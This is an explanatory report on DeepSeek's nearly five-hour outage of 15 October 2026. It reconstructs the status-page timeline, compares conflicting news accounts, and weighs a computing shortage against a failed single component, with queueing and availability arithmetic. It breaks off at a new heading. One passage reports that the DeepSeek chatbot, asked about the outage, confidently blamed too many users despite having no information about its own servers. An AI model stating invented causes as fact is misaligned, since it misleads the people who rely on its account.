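# The DeepSeek outage of 15 October 2026

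## The outage of 15 October 2026 and the service it hit

On Thursday 15 October 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek lost much of its service for nearly five hours during the working morning. The outage affected its free chatbot and its API, which other companies pay by use to connect their software to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek apologised that afternoon and refunded a week of API spending. Its only indication of the cause was a promise to remove "single-point dependencies", components that have no backup and whose failure stops everything that relies on them.

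### DeepSeek, its users and its models

DeepSeek is a startup based in Hangzhou, China. It became known abroad for cheap models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on other servers. Most people know the company through its free chatbot, available on the web and as a phone app. Developers use its API to build DeepSeek's models into their own products. A firm that sells a coding assistant, for example, can send its customers' questions to DeepSeek and show the replies under its own brand. When the API fails, the assistant also fails for those customers, who may never have heard of DeepSeek.

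DeepSeek charges API customers by the token. Its *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark, though a long word is often split into several tokens. Customers pay for both input and output tokens, and output tokens cost more.

DeepSeek had about 129 million monthly active users in June 2026, according to the research firm QuestMobile, which placed it third among apps in China built around AI from the start. Liu Xiaojie (2026), *DeepSeek修好了，此前崩了近5小时*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, also cites a worldwide ranking from 5 October by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which placed DeepSeek 14th among AI apps and fifth among AI websites. Both measure use of the consumer product over a month and exclude traffic that reaches DeepSeek through other companies' software. No outlet reported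 how many people tried to use the service that morning.

At the time, the API offered two models, V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro. In its launch post for V4.1 Flash, dated 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) gave the model's size as 552 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The model uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which keeps it cheap to run. DeepSeek also reported that it beat the older V4 Pro on benchmarks. The company therefore planned to retire V4 Pro and, from noon on 14 September, to send every request for it to V4.1 Flash until a future V4.1 Pro was ready.

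DeepSeek seems not to have carried out that plan. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, DeepSeek reversed it before it took effect and kept V4 Pro running as a separate model. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but a later fault is consistent with its account. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), a tracker's log of a three-minute dip, lists the V4 Pro API as the only service affected, which would be odd if V4.1 Flash had been answering all of V4 Pro's requests. So on 15 October DeepSeek was probably running two separate models behind the API, and both had trouble that morning. The updated Flash model, V4.1-Flash-1017, was not one of them, because DeepSeek (2026) released it two days later, on 17 October.

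### The path of a request

Large model services share a general layout, and DeepSeek's price list and launch post give some details of its service. Suppose someone pastes an essay into the chatbot and asks for a shorter version.

The text first reaches the gateway, which checks requests and passes them on. For chat users, the gateway mainly checks the login. For API customers, it also checks that the account has money in it and that the customer is not sending too many requests at once. DeepSeek's price list of early September set the limit at 500 simultaneous requests for V4 Pro and 2,500 for V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash. If the gateway rejects a request or cannot reach the systems behind it, the user gets an error message and the model never receives the text.

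The gateway passes the request to the scheduler, the software that assigns requests to servers. It must track which machines run which model and how busy each one is. It also groups requests from many people so that the chips can process them together, which is far more efficient than processing them individually. A service can therefore have plenty of working chips and still return no answers if the scheduler has lost track of them or cannot send them work.

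The scheduler sends the essay to the inference cluster. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and the cluster is the group of servers that does this. In its launch post, DeepSeek invites outside organisations with 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster to deploy V4.1 Flash on a large scale, which gives some idea of the scale involved. The model first reads the whole input, then writes its answer one token at a time, computing each new token from everything that came before.

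To avoid working through the entire essay again for every word of the answer, the servers keep a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already read. The cache also helps when the user sends a second message, because the software resubmits the whole conversation and the model can reuse the stored results for the old part. DeepSeek's prices reflect the work saved. In early September, outside peak hours, a million input tokens on V4 Pro cost $0.66 if the model had to read them afresh and $0.022, a thirtieth as much, if the results were in the cache. The cache takes up both the fast memory beside the chips and ordinary solid-state drives. According to DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the drive space that the previous generation did.

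The gateway passes each token back to the user's screen as the model produces it, so a chatbot's answer appears bit by bit. For API customers, the system counts the tokens and deducts the price.

A break anywhere along this path looks much the same to users, who get no answer. On the day of the outage, Liu Xingliang, who heads the DCCI internet research institute, told the financial news outlet Zhongxin Jingwei that the chat window is the front of a complex system in which the failure of any key link can affect users, and that the model itself need not be at fault (*崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？*, 2026).

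### From 8:11 to 13:04

Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from DeepSeek's status page, where the company publicly logs faults and their repair. Each fault gets an entry that moves through four fixed stages. DeepSeek (2025) marked an outage on 16 December 2025 as "investigating" at 17:11, "identified" at 17:18, "monitoring" at 17:29, once a fix was in place, and "resolved" at 17:47. Each stage has stock wording, so DeepSeek's announcement that it has identified the cause reads the same whatever the cause is. The entry for the three-minute dip of 25 November used the same sentence.

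TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) links to the status site's entry for 15 October, which has its own URL. Several news outlets took times from the entry that day, and those times agree. All times here are Beijing time.

Caixin's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (2026), which gives the fullest reading of the entry, reports that the V4 Pro API, the V4.1 Flash API and the chat service went one after another into partial outage or degraded performance from 8:11 a.m. Beijing time. International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) cited a community tracker, according to which reports surged on the outage-reporting site Downdetector from 8:24 a.m. in Beijing, or 8:24 p.m. on Wednesday in the eastern United States. Downdetector put the start of the problems at 8:56 in a post on X.

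At 9:06 DeepSeek moved the entry to "identified" and wrote that it was carrying out a fix. At 9:08 the chat service, which had been faltering, stopped completely, according to Caixin. No other outlet gives the 9:08 time, but it fits what users described over the following hours, and Caixin took it from the same page as the rest of its timeline. Either the repair required taking chat down, or the fault was still spreading when engineers believed they understood it, and the published times are compatible with both.

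The status entry did not change for more than three and a half hours after that. Zhao Ying reported in *Deepseek服务器宕机，中断3小时仍未恢复*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that at 11:00 the service was still down and the status was still "identified". At 12:49 DeepSeek reported that the fix was in place and it was monitoring the results. At 13:04 it declared the service restored.

*DeepSeek午间已修复，崩溃时长近5小时* (2026), from the large Chinese news portal Ifeng, treats 12:49 as the end of the fault. Caixin, Yicai and DeepSeek's later notice to API customers use 13:04. That is the better end point because DeepSeek was still checking at 12:49 whether the fix had held. Caixin and Yicai both give the total as 4 hours and 52 minutes. Subtracting the start time from the end time gives 4 hours and 53 minutes, but the seconds left out of the clock times would explain the difference.

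The outage came at a particularly bad time for users in China. DeepSeek charges double at peak times to shift work that can wait to quieter hours, and its price list from early September gave the weekday peaks as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00. If those hours still applied in October, the outage covered the entire morning peak.

### What users saw

People who sent a message on the web page or in the app got the notice "server temporarily unavailable". Zhao described an orange retry mark beside unsent messages on both Android phones and iPhones. Logging in again, switching networks or using another device made no difference, which rules out users' own equipment as the cause and suggests the fault was on DeepSeek's side of the connection.

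In *DeepSeek 出现全球服务宕机，5小时后才恢复*, a report for the technology site DoNews, Yang Liang (2026) collected accounts from other users, who described pages that never finished loading and notices such as "server busy" and "messages too frequent, please try again later". These notices are weak evidence of the cause, because programmers choose the wording in advance for a broad class of failures. "Busy" suggests too many users and "too frequent" suggests a limit on each person's messages, but a gateway that cannot reach the servers behind it may well produce any of these notices.

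The fault also affected users outside China. Yang mentioned Luxembourg, Poland and New York among the places from which users complained to StatusGator, another tracking service, which received 86 reports in 24 hours. International Business Times cited figures by which 57 per cent of reports concerned the app, while other users had trouble with the website or with logging in. These numbers do not measure the size of the fault, because people who file complaints on English-language tracking sites are a tiny and unrepresentative share of DeepSeek's users.

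Users on Chinese social media wrote of half-edited articles, half-written code and theses due, and Ifeng quoted one who was already in tears. According to Zhao, developers and the products they had built on the API encountered failed requests and abnormal responses. Ifeng also noted that DeepSeek put up no prominent announcement during the outage. The company posted updates only on its status page, which ordinary chatbot users would have had to know about and look for.

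### Where the reports conflict

The reports disagree about which services failed. Comparing their publication times shows that this is partly because the outlets looked at the page at different times. The earliest report, National Business Daily's *DeepSeek崩了* (2026), is a news flash from 9:20.

| Report | Published (Beijing time) | Services named | Stage of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Business Daily | 9:20 | Chat, V4.1 Flash API | Investigating |
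| International Business Times | 11:25 | Chat, V4.1 Flash API | Investigating |
| Zhao | 11:46 | Chat, V4.1 Flash API | Identified |
| Ifeng | 13:09 | Chat, V4 Pro API, V4.1 Flash API | Fix in place |
| Liu | 13:27 | Chat, "V4.1 Pro" API, V4.1 Flash API | Restored |
| Yang | 14:34 | Chat, V4 Pro API, V4.1 Flash API | Restored |
| TechNode | 14:38 | Chat, V4 Pro API, V4.1 Flash API | Fix in place |
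| Caixin | 16:54 | Chat, V4 Pro API, V4.1 Flash API | Restored |

Liu's "V4.1 Pro" is almost certainly a mistake for V4 Pro. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026) repeats it, but that article is the English version of the same reporter's story, so it is not independent support. In September DeepSeek still described V4.1 Pro as a future model, and DeepSeek's (2026) API release list, which runs to 13 November, does not include it. Later status entries also name V4 Pro, including a 7 November entry reproduced in outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026).

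The absence of V4 Pro from every report published before the repair is harder to explain. Its API may have failed later in the morning than the others, or DeepSeek may have added it to the entry only afterwards, once it had worked out which services the fault had affected. It is also unclear which service failed first. Caixin puts V4 Pro first among the services that failed in turn from 8:11, but this is probably just the order in which the status page always lists them, since the entry of 7 November also has V4 Pro, then V4.1 Flash, then chat.

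The two reports that say DeepSeek was still investigating, one of them from more than two hours after 9:06, seem to be out of date, perhaps because the reporters used a page loaded earlier. Zhao checked at about 11:00 and found the later stage. The early reports do include a detail that the later ones lack. National Business Daily recorded a notice of degraded performance for the web service and API, while International Business Times gave the title as "DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable". If both were describing the page before 9:06, DeepSeek either began with the milder description and changed it to the more serious one within the hour, or had two notices up at the same time.

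The word "partially" in the title of DeepSeek's status entry has caused most of the confusion. Status pages generally use "degraded performance" for a service that works but is slow or unreliable, "partial outage" for one that fails for some requests or users, and "full outage" for the most severe level. DeepSeek used a stronger title, "DeepSeek Web/API Service Not Available", in December 2025 for a fault that lasted just over half an hour. It used the softer title on 15 October even though, by Caixin's reading, the chatbot was entirely down from 9:08.

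The two descriptions can be reconciled. A status page gives the whole incident a title and also grades each service separately, and Caixin was evidently reading the separate grades. If chat is down but some API requests still get through, the incident as a whole is partial. Yang's mention of a red notice on the page fits this, since red usually marks the most serious grade, although colours vary between providers. A chatbot user who read "partially unavailable" at ten in the morning would still have been misled.

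The evidence does not show that the API failed completely. Caixin reported that both APIs were in partial outage or had degraded performance, but were never fully down. In its notice to API customers, which Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (2026) printed in full, DeepSeek blamed a fault in the service system and conceded that the API "could not be used normally" from 8:11 to 13:04. This wording covers the whole period and does not distinguish between the two models, but it does not mean the API was completely unusable. Zhao's summary said that the web service and the API had failed together, but the failed requests and abnormal responses described in the same article would fit a service that was still answering some of the time. The hourly share of API requests that failed would settle the question, but DeepSeek has not released that figure. Until it does, the safest description is that the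 chatbot stopped completely for most of the morning and the API was unreliable throughout, to a degree that only DeepSeek and its larger customers can know.

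## The view that DeepSeek ran short of computing power

News outlets published the first explanation, a shortage of computing power, while the chatbot was still down. At 11:06 Sina Tech (2026), in *DeepSeek崩了！实测提示“服务器暂时不可用”*, called the outage at least DeepSeek's 18th large fault of the year and attributed the core problem to a severe imbalance between the supply of computing power and the demand for it. Forty minutes later, Zhao's report for Wallstreetcn carried nearly the same sentence. At 11:49 Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek崩了3小时仍未修复，年内已发生多次故障* (2026), for Yicai, cited "industry analysis" that the crash might stem from a problem with computing supply. Liu repeated this claim once the service was back.

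None of these reports names an analyst. Sina Tech cited "public information" and Zhao cited "statistics". Such sources might support a count of faults, but they can hardly show why DeepSeek's servers failed that morning. Their sentences are so alike that they probably share an origin, and they should count as one report.

Zhongxin Jingwei reported that it asked the chatbot about the morning's outage after the repair. Its answer was that its servers could not cope with so many users, and that worldwide instability in AI services might have contributed. This is not evidence that DeepSeek ran short of computing power, because a language model has no information about the servers it runs on unless someone gives it their logs. "Too many users" is also a common explanation for a website going down. A telecoms engineer who spoke to the same outlet nevertheless took the answer into account when judging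 that a fault in the scheduling of computing power was the more likely cause.

The better arguments for this view came later. Tian Feng, a commentator who heads the Kuaisi Manxiang research institute, made the fullest case in The Paper's *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026), published the day after the outage. Three weeks later, China News Weekly's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026) added demand figures.

### Signs of tight capacity

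Tian argued that DeepSeek had little computing power to spare, inferring this from its peak pricing and a cap on requests during a model test. A company whose servers are nearly full cannot absorb a busy morning or the loss of a few machines.

DeepSeek's peak pricing is the better evidence of a shortage. On 29 June the company emailed developers that it would introduce peak pricing "to allocate resources more reasonably and improve service stability", according to Yicai's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价引热议* (2026). The new prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. Tian thinks a company that uses prices to reduce peak demand does not have much spare capacity at those times.

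DeepSeek also charged more than it had first announced. In June it planned a peak price of 12 yuan per million output tokens on V4 Pro. By early September its price list gave $3.96, more than twice as much. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) had reported the rise for Bloomberg in August. High prices ration scarce capacity, but they also bring in money, and DeepSeek was preparing to list on the stock market.

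When DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September, it cut the off-peak price of fresh input on its Flash models from $0.22 to $0.15 per million tokens, and of output from $0.66 to $0.60. A company that could not meet demand would be unlikely to cut prices unless the new model had freed some capacity, which was one of its purposes. In the paper on V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek presents the smaller key-value cache as a way to reduce the strain on memory and allow deployment on a larger scale. However, DeepSeek confirms in its *Change Log* (2026) that it kept V4 Pro running after 14 September "in response to user demand", so the servers behind that older and more expensive model did not become free as planned.

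The cap on requests during the trial of V4.1 Flash is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems. TechNode reported that each account could have 20 requests in progress at once, as did Liu (2026) in *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests*. The trial lasted only about two days, under a model name that included its expiry date. The regular models kept their far higher limits during the trial, and after its release V4.1 Flash had a limit of 2,500, the same as its predecessor and 125 times the trial limit. The cap shows that DeepSeek set aside few servers for a short test, as most companies would. According to its price list, DeepSeek had not lowered the regular limits by 29 October, two weeks after the outage. The company also offers higher limits on request at no extra charge, according to its documentation.

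DeepSeek now limits requests from every account, a stricter policy than it had in early 2025. In January of that year Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted with surprise that, according to its documentation, DeepSeek did not limit requests and only answered more slowly when its servers were under pressure.

The most direct testimony of a shortage came from APIYI, a reseller. In August it told customers in *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026) that when DeepSeek's official capacity fell short, it sent requests through BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which cost more. APIYI was explaining why it would charge the peak price at all hours, so it had an interest in the claim. It was also in a position to know, since a reseller notices when its supplier turns requests away. The notice came two months before the outage and predates V4.1 Flash.

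### Figures for demand

China News Weekly placed these company matters in the context of a national shortage. According to official figures it cited, China's daily token use grew 5,000-fold, from 100 billion in early 2024 to 500 trillion in June 2026. Over the same period, the country's computing capacity for AI roughly tripled, from 725.3 to 2,185 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). The magazine concluded that demand had grown more than 1,600 times as steeply as supply and that the gap must lead to queues, higher prices or lower availability. An investor in Hong Kong told the magazine that DeepSeek was in trouble because its infrastructure lagged behind user growth, and that it urgently needed to expand capacity.

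The ratio of 1,600 between the two growth rates does not measure a shortage, because token use started from almost nothing. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. If models used 16 billion parameters for every token, as V4.1 Flash does when writing, all 500 trillion daily tokens would take about 185 EFLOPS, less than a tenth of China's rated capacity. Computing power may well be scarce, because real chips reach only part of their rated speed, many models are larger and training takes a big share. But a national average cannot show how much DeepSeek had available on 15 October.

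The magazine's figures for DeepSeek itself come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. In the week of 19 to 25 October, V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens there, 801 per cent more than the week before and the most of any model in the world. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, processed 7.22 trillion in a week at the end of July.

The surge came too late to explain the outage. An increase of 801 per cent means that the total was about nine times that of the previous week, 12 to 18 October, when the outage occurred. The total for that week was therefore roughly 3.7 trillion tokens, only half the figure for V4 Flash in late July. The outage can account for little of the difference, since it lasted five hours, or 3 per cent of the week. OpenRouter can also send requests for an open-weight model to other companies' servers, so its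 totals do not measure the load on DeepSeek's. Demand through DeepSeek's own app and API may have been rising sharply that week, but the OpenRouter numbers do not show it.

### How overload affects a service

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, and requests arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest textbook model of such a queue, a request waits an average of λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) seconds before work on it begins, where μ is the capacity (here 100) and λ is the number of requests arriving each second.

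| Requests arriving per second | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.04 seconds | 3 |
| 95 | 0.19 seconds | 18 |
| 99 | 0.99 seconds | 98 |

Going from 80 to 99 requests a second adds less than a quarter to the load but makes the wait about 25 times as long. Random arrivals come in clumps, and only spare capacity can clear them. The service can work off 20 waiting requests a second at a load of 80 but only one at 99, so at the higher load even a small clump takes a long time to clear, and the next one arrives before it has gone. The waits in the table are short because each request in the example takes about a hundredth of a second. A chatbot's answer takes far longer and a cluster handles thousands at a time, but waits rise just as steeply near full capacity. Tian's point about a thin margin matters because a service that seems healthy at 95 per cent of capacity can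 be in serious trouble once the load rises a few per cent more.

Above 100 requests a second there is no stable average, because the queue keeps growing. At 120 requests a second, it gains 20 every second. After 50 minutes, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new one would need ten minutes to reach the front. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, the server closes the connection if the model has not begun work on an API request after ten minutes. From then on, the service in the example would drop 20 requests a second and still answer the other 100.

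Simple overload makes a service slow and unreliable without stopping it. That fits what API customers experienced on 15 October, when some requests apparently still got through. It fits the chatbot less well, which apparently stopped altogether. But overload can stop a service completely if servers run out of memory and crash, or if they are busy answering requests that users have already abandoned and sent again.

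The shortage theory could also explain the chatbot's failure as a deliberate shutdown. The chat service stopped two minutes after DeepSeek marked the cause as identified, and a company short of capacity might well switch off its free product to keep its paying customers connected. No outlet has reported that DeepSeek did so, and a deliberate shutdown would fit other kinds of fault too.

### Testing a new model on busy servers

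Tian proposed that a model launch could explain why the service failed on that particular morning, which a thin margin alone does not. Companies usually test a model on a small share of real traffic before releasing it. If DeepSeek runs these tests on the servers that also answer its users, Tian argued, it has to fit another model of several hundred billion parameters into a machine room that is almost full. Spare capacity would then be lowest just before and after a launch.

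The idea resembles a popular belief among DeepSeek's users that a crash means a new model is on the way. Tian thought this belief was largely hindsight. DeepSeek releases something new every month or two, so anyone who looks back at the few weeks after a crash will probably find a release.

DeepSeek's change log lists model releases on 24 April, 31 July, 13 August, 21 August, 10 September and 17 October 2026. Of the 176 days between the first and the last, 83, or 47 per cent, fall in the three weeks before a release. Someone who took every fault as a sign of a release within three weeks would therefore be right about half the time, even if the faults had nothing to do with the releases.

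The outage of 15 October was a much closer match, because V4.1-Flash-1017 came out two days later. Only about one day in 18 over that period fell so close before a release. But Yicai counted at least ten large faults in the year up to the outage, and Sina Tech at least 18, so we would expect roughly one to fall that close before a release by chance.

The release was also modest, and was not the awaited V4.1 Pro. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), a set of instructions from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, describes the October version as a minor update that changes only the weights, the values of the model's parameters. The architecture, configuration and memory requirements stayed the same. A copy takes up about 511 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. DeepSeek spreads its models over far more hardware to serve them efficiently, but a small trial need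 not have taken much computing power away from users.

On the same day, DeepSeek opened its search engine to developers and moved its website and app to the new model. Replacing the model for everyone should strain capacity more than a trial does, since servers cannot handle requests while they load new weights. Yet China News Weekly's list of status-page faults for October includes none on 17 October. That was a Saturday, with less office traffic, so this is an imperfect test. Still, Tian's proposed trigger remains a conditional conjecture. DeepSeek must have tested the new version somewhere in the days before the launch, but it has not said where.

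### Moving servers between research and users

More than a year before the outage, DeepSeek described sharing hardware between its users and its own researchers. Zhidongxi (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, reported on 1 March 2025 that the company had published details of how it ran its V3 and R1 models, including a daily cost of $87,072. According to the full text, reproduced by the computing vendor Atlas Cloud, traffic was heavy by day and light at night, so DeepSeek used all the servers in that system to answer users during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. A few days before Zhidongxi's report, DeepSeek had begun offering discounts of up to 75 per cent between 00:30 and 8:30 to draw work into the idle hours, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%*.

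If DeepSeek still worked this way in October 2026, it would have been moving servers from research back to serving users at about the time the fault began. A delay in that move would have left too few machines for the morning's traffic, even though the company owned enough. But nothing published since shows that DeepSeek still does this.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the generation before V4.1, comes closest among DeepSeek's recent papers to offering evidence for this view. One passage describes how models generate practice answers during training. The company's cluster has a scheduler that can interrupt any task at any time to free hardware for urgent work, so the software records each token as the model writes it, and an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. DeepSeek could use such a scheduler to move servers to the chatbot in the morning, but the passage does not place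 the chatbot or the API on the same machines.

### Timing and traffic limits

The fault began at 8:11, which is early for a simple overload. DeepSeek's peak prices started at 9:00, and the company presumably chose the hours from its own traffic. Its price list of 29 October has the same hours, so they almost certainly applied on 15 October. Load may have been climbing quickly before nine as people started work, but a service that was merely too small should still have failed later in the morning, when more people were using it.

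A shortage of computing power should also have caused another failure after lunch. The afternoon peak began about an hour after the repair, and users had a morning's postponed work to catch up on. China News Weekly's list has no second fault that day, and none on the Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday of the same week, which had the same peak hours. DeepSeek may have added servers as part of the repair, but it has not said so.

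A temporary loss of capacity would fit the timing of the outage better. In the queue example, a service that normally receives 80 requests a second becomes overloaded if a fault cuts its capacity from 100 to 75. Users would see all the signs of excess demand although demand had not changed. In that case, having little spare capacity would have made the outage worse, but the cause would be whatever reduced the capacity.

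Companies can also keep a busy service from failing by rejecting some requests at the gateway so that the servers can finish the rest. DeepSeek already does this for any API account that exceeds its limit, but those limits would not have been enough by themselves because they apply to each account separately. A thousand accounts, each within the limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests on V4.1 Flash, could together have 2.5 million requests in progress. To protect the whole service, DeepSeek would have needed to limit total traffic, for instance by letting only some chatbot users in at a time.

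An executive at an AI cloud company, whom The Paper did not name, thought an extreme shortage of computing power was the root cause of the interruption. But the executive also said that limiting traffic can keep a service stable when capacity is tight, and that better operations could have made the failure less severe.

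## The view that one component failed or was badly operated

A service with plenty of computing power can still go down if a part that everything relies on breaks or an engineer makes a mistake. Several people suspected a cause of this kind after the outage. Those who came closest to naming a particular fault spoke anonymously, and no outlet reported that any of them had seen DeepSeek's systems.

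### A fault in scheduling or at a cloud partner

An insider at another model company told Zhongxin Jingwei on the day of the outage that the inference cluster and the scheduling layer might have failed. The insider specifically suspected the gateway of a scheduling cluster at some of DeepSeek's cloud partners, and argued that the outage had lasted too long to be caused by DeepSeek's own bug, which the company would have fixed quickly.

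If DeepSeek rents some of its servers, requests for them have to pass through the cloud company's systems. A broken gateway there would stop requests from reaching servers that were working normally. DeepSeek's engineers might find the problem within an hour and then have to wait for the cloud company to fix it. That would fit the timeline, since DeepSeek marked the cause as identified at 9:06 and the service came back at 13:04.

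However, the length of an outage is weak evidence of whose fault it was, since companies can take many hours to repair their own software, as Amazon did in 2025. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek's own chatbot or API depended on a cloud partner. The reseller APIYI sent some requests through BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, but it made that arrangement itself, for its own customers. A gateway failure at a large cloud company would probably have affected other customers too, and none of the reports on the outage mentions any.

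The unnamed telecoms engineer who leaned towards a scheduling fault called the outage an infrastructure failure in the supply chain. This adds little support because the engineer relied on the chatbot's answer.

### Configuration mistakes and immature operations

The same engineer said an operating error might have damaged the configuration, the settings that tell software things like which servers exist and where to send requests. Engineers often send the same settings to every server, so one wrong value can disable the backups along with the main servers. But engineers can usually fix this by restoring the old settings, which should not take four hours unless the mistake caused further damage or the servers were slow to restart.

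Liu Xingliang of the DCCI institute told Zhongxin Jingwei that AI services usually fail for one of three reasons: a surge in traffic, a fault in servers, networks or storage, or a problem during a change to the model, software or settings. DeepSeek was preparing changes, since it released a new version of V4.1 Flash two days later. Yang noticed that an account for DeepSeek Harness, the company's platform for running AI agents, appeared on the video site Bilibili at about the time of the outage. Users wondered whether the two were connected, but a new social media account is not evidence that engineers were changing the servers, and Yang found no official evidence linking the outage to Harness or to a new model.

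The executive at an AI cloud company who spoke to The Paper blamed immature operations. The executive said that the quality of operations is generally the biggest factor unless the fault came from outside, and that DeepSeek's operations were probably still incomplete. A model company needs a full test environment, a staging environment that resembles the live service, gradual upgrades that start with a few servers, traffic control, and a way to roll back to the previous version. With gradual upgrades, a bad change affects perhaps one server in a hundred before somebody notices.

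This is sensible advice, but the executive's company sells cloud computing and benefits when customers conclude that a model company cannot run a reliable service by itself. The executive also thought the root cause was an extreme shortage of computing power, so the remarks do not support blaming poor operations instead of a shortage. Tian Feng, whom The Paper did name, likewise combined the two explanations. He thought research and training determined DeepSeek's pace and its operations staff could only try to keep up.

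One piece of outside evidence weakly supports this view. According to a headline listed under Zhao's article, the technology outlet QbitAI reported on 3 October that DeepSeek had many openings in its elastic computing team and particularly needed senior engineers. Elastic computing generally means adding and removing computing resources as demand changes. The openings may reflect a shortage of experienced staff or just ordinary growth, and the headline does not connect the team with the chatbot or the API.

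The larger problem is that "immature operations" fits almost any outage. A configuration mistake, a broken gateway and a badly handled surge in traffic would all support the executive's view. Poor preparation can explain why a fault spread or lasted so long, but it doesn't identify the initial fault.

### What DeepSeek's promise concedes

DeepSeek's only public hint about the cause is a phrase in its notice to API customers. In the Chinese text, which Yang reprinted, the company promises to *quánmiàn shūlǐ bìng bōlí dāndiǎn yīlài*, roughly "comb through comprehensively and strip out single-point dependencies". Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026) translates this as "identifying and removing single-point dependencies".

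The promise makes sense only if DeepSeek believed that it had at least one such dependency. The company made the promise in the same sentence as its vow to prevent similar problems, so it probably thought that a missing backup had made this outage possible or made it worse. The Chinese wording does not show whether DeepSeek meant one dependency or several, because the noun has the same form in the singular and the plural.

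This still does not explain the outage, because a component without a backup can work for years. An explanation would have to include which component stopped and why. A machine may have broken, a program may have crashed, or somebody may have changed a setting. DeepSeek presumably knew by the afternoon, since it had marked the cause as identified that morning, but it described the event only as a fault in its service system. The company declined to comment when The Paper asked about the outage.

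The phrase does not rule out a shortage of computing power either, since a single-point dependency could also be one pool of servers, one data centre or one supplier that every service relies on. DeepSeek promised to remove dependencies and did not mention adding servers, which counts slightly against a shortage. But a company preparing to list on the stock market has reasons not to disclose that it cannot meet demand.

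The English version makes the repair work sound further along than it was. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek had launched an investigation and "carried out a thorough overhaul". In the Chinese version, DeepSeek had only started both, which is more believable because the service had been back for just a few hours.

### How reliability falls along a chain

Single-point dependencies matter because their failures add up. Suppose an answer needs five components: the gateway, the scheduler, the servers that read the input, the servers that write the output and the store for cached results. Each works 99.9 per cent of the time, they fail independently, and none has a backup. The service then works 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5 per cent. It is down for almost 44 hours a year, although each component is down for less than nine.

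Suppose DeepSeek adds a second scheduler that can take over immediately. Both schedulers are down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, so the pair works 99.9999 per cent of the time. The service as a whole improves only to 0.999⁴ × 0.999999, or about 99.6 per cent, because the other four components still have no backup.

| Arrangement | Availability | Time down per year |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
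| Five in a chain | 99.50% | 43.7 hours |
| Five in a chain, one duplicated | 99.60% | 35.0 hours |
| All five duplicated | 99.9995% | 2.6 minutes |
| All five duplicated, but a tenth of each component's downtime also hits its backup | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |

This is why a company would look for all its single-point dependencies, not only the one that failed. This remedy is limited, as the last row shows, because a bug or a bad setting often affects both copies. Even if such shared faults account for only a tenth of the downtime, the expected annual total rises from less than three minutes to more than four hours.

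DeepSeek's uptime from August to October is in the same range as that of the chain without backups. China News Weekly, citing the status page, reported 99.46 per cent for the V4.1 Flash API and 99.74 per cent for the V4 Pro API. This similarity is not evidence that DeepSeek's system works like the example. The V4 Pro figure implies 5.7 hours of downtime over the three months, and the outage of 15 October could account for 4.9 of them, depending on how the page counts partial outages. The chain calculation gives a long-run average, so it cannot show why one fault lasted all morning.

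### Three services failing together

The chatbot and the APIs for both models had trouble on the same morning, which is good evidence that they had something in common. If each had a serious fault on one day in 30 and the faults were unrelated, all three would fail on the same day about once in 27,000 days, or 74 years.

The services could have shared many things. Mishra (2025), in *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, summarised DeepSeek's published overview of its V3 and R1 system, in which an API server and load balancers sit in front of the machines that run the model. Load balancers distribute requests among servers, which is part of what a scheduler does. They may also have shared a network, a storage system, a login database or a building's power supply.

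A shortage in a shared pool of servers would look the same from outside. If DeepSeek moves machines between V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash and the chatbot as demand changes, a shortage in one soon becomes a shortage in all three. The failure can also spread without any shared part, because developers who get errors from one model may send their requests to the other. That might explain why V4 Pro was missing from the early reports. The joint failure therefore counts against three separate faults, but it does not favour a broken component over a shortage.

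The difference between the chatbot and the APIs is more informative. The chatbot stopped completely, while some API requests apparently still got through. If a single gateway or scheduler had served both and failed completely, the APIs should have stopped too. Either the shared component was only partly broken, or the chatbot also relied on something the APIs did not need, such as its login system or its store of past conversations.

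Li Wangminghui, an associate professor at Tongji University's College of Electronic and Information Engineering, told China News Weekly that service interruptions under heavy simultaneous use may involve traffic scheduling, resource isolation, backups or recovery from faults. Resource isolation means keeping services apart so that a problem in one does not use up the resources another needs. Li was speaking of such outages in general, and her list covers both a failed component and an overload that spread because nothing contained it.

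### Models that run on many machines

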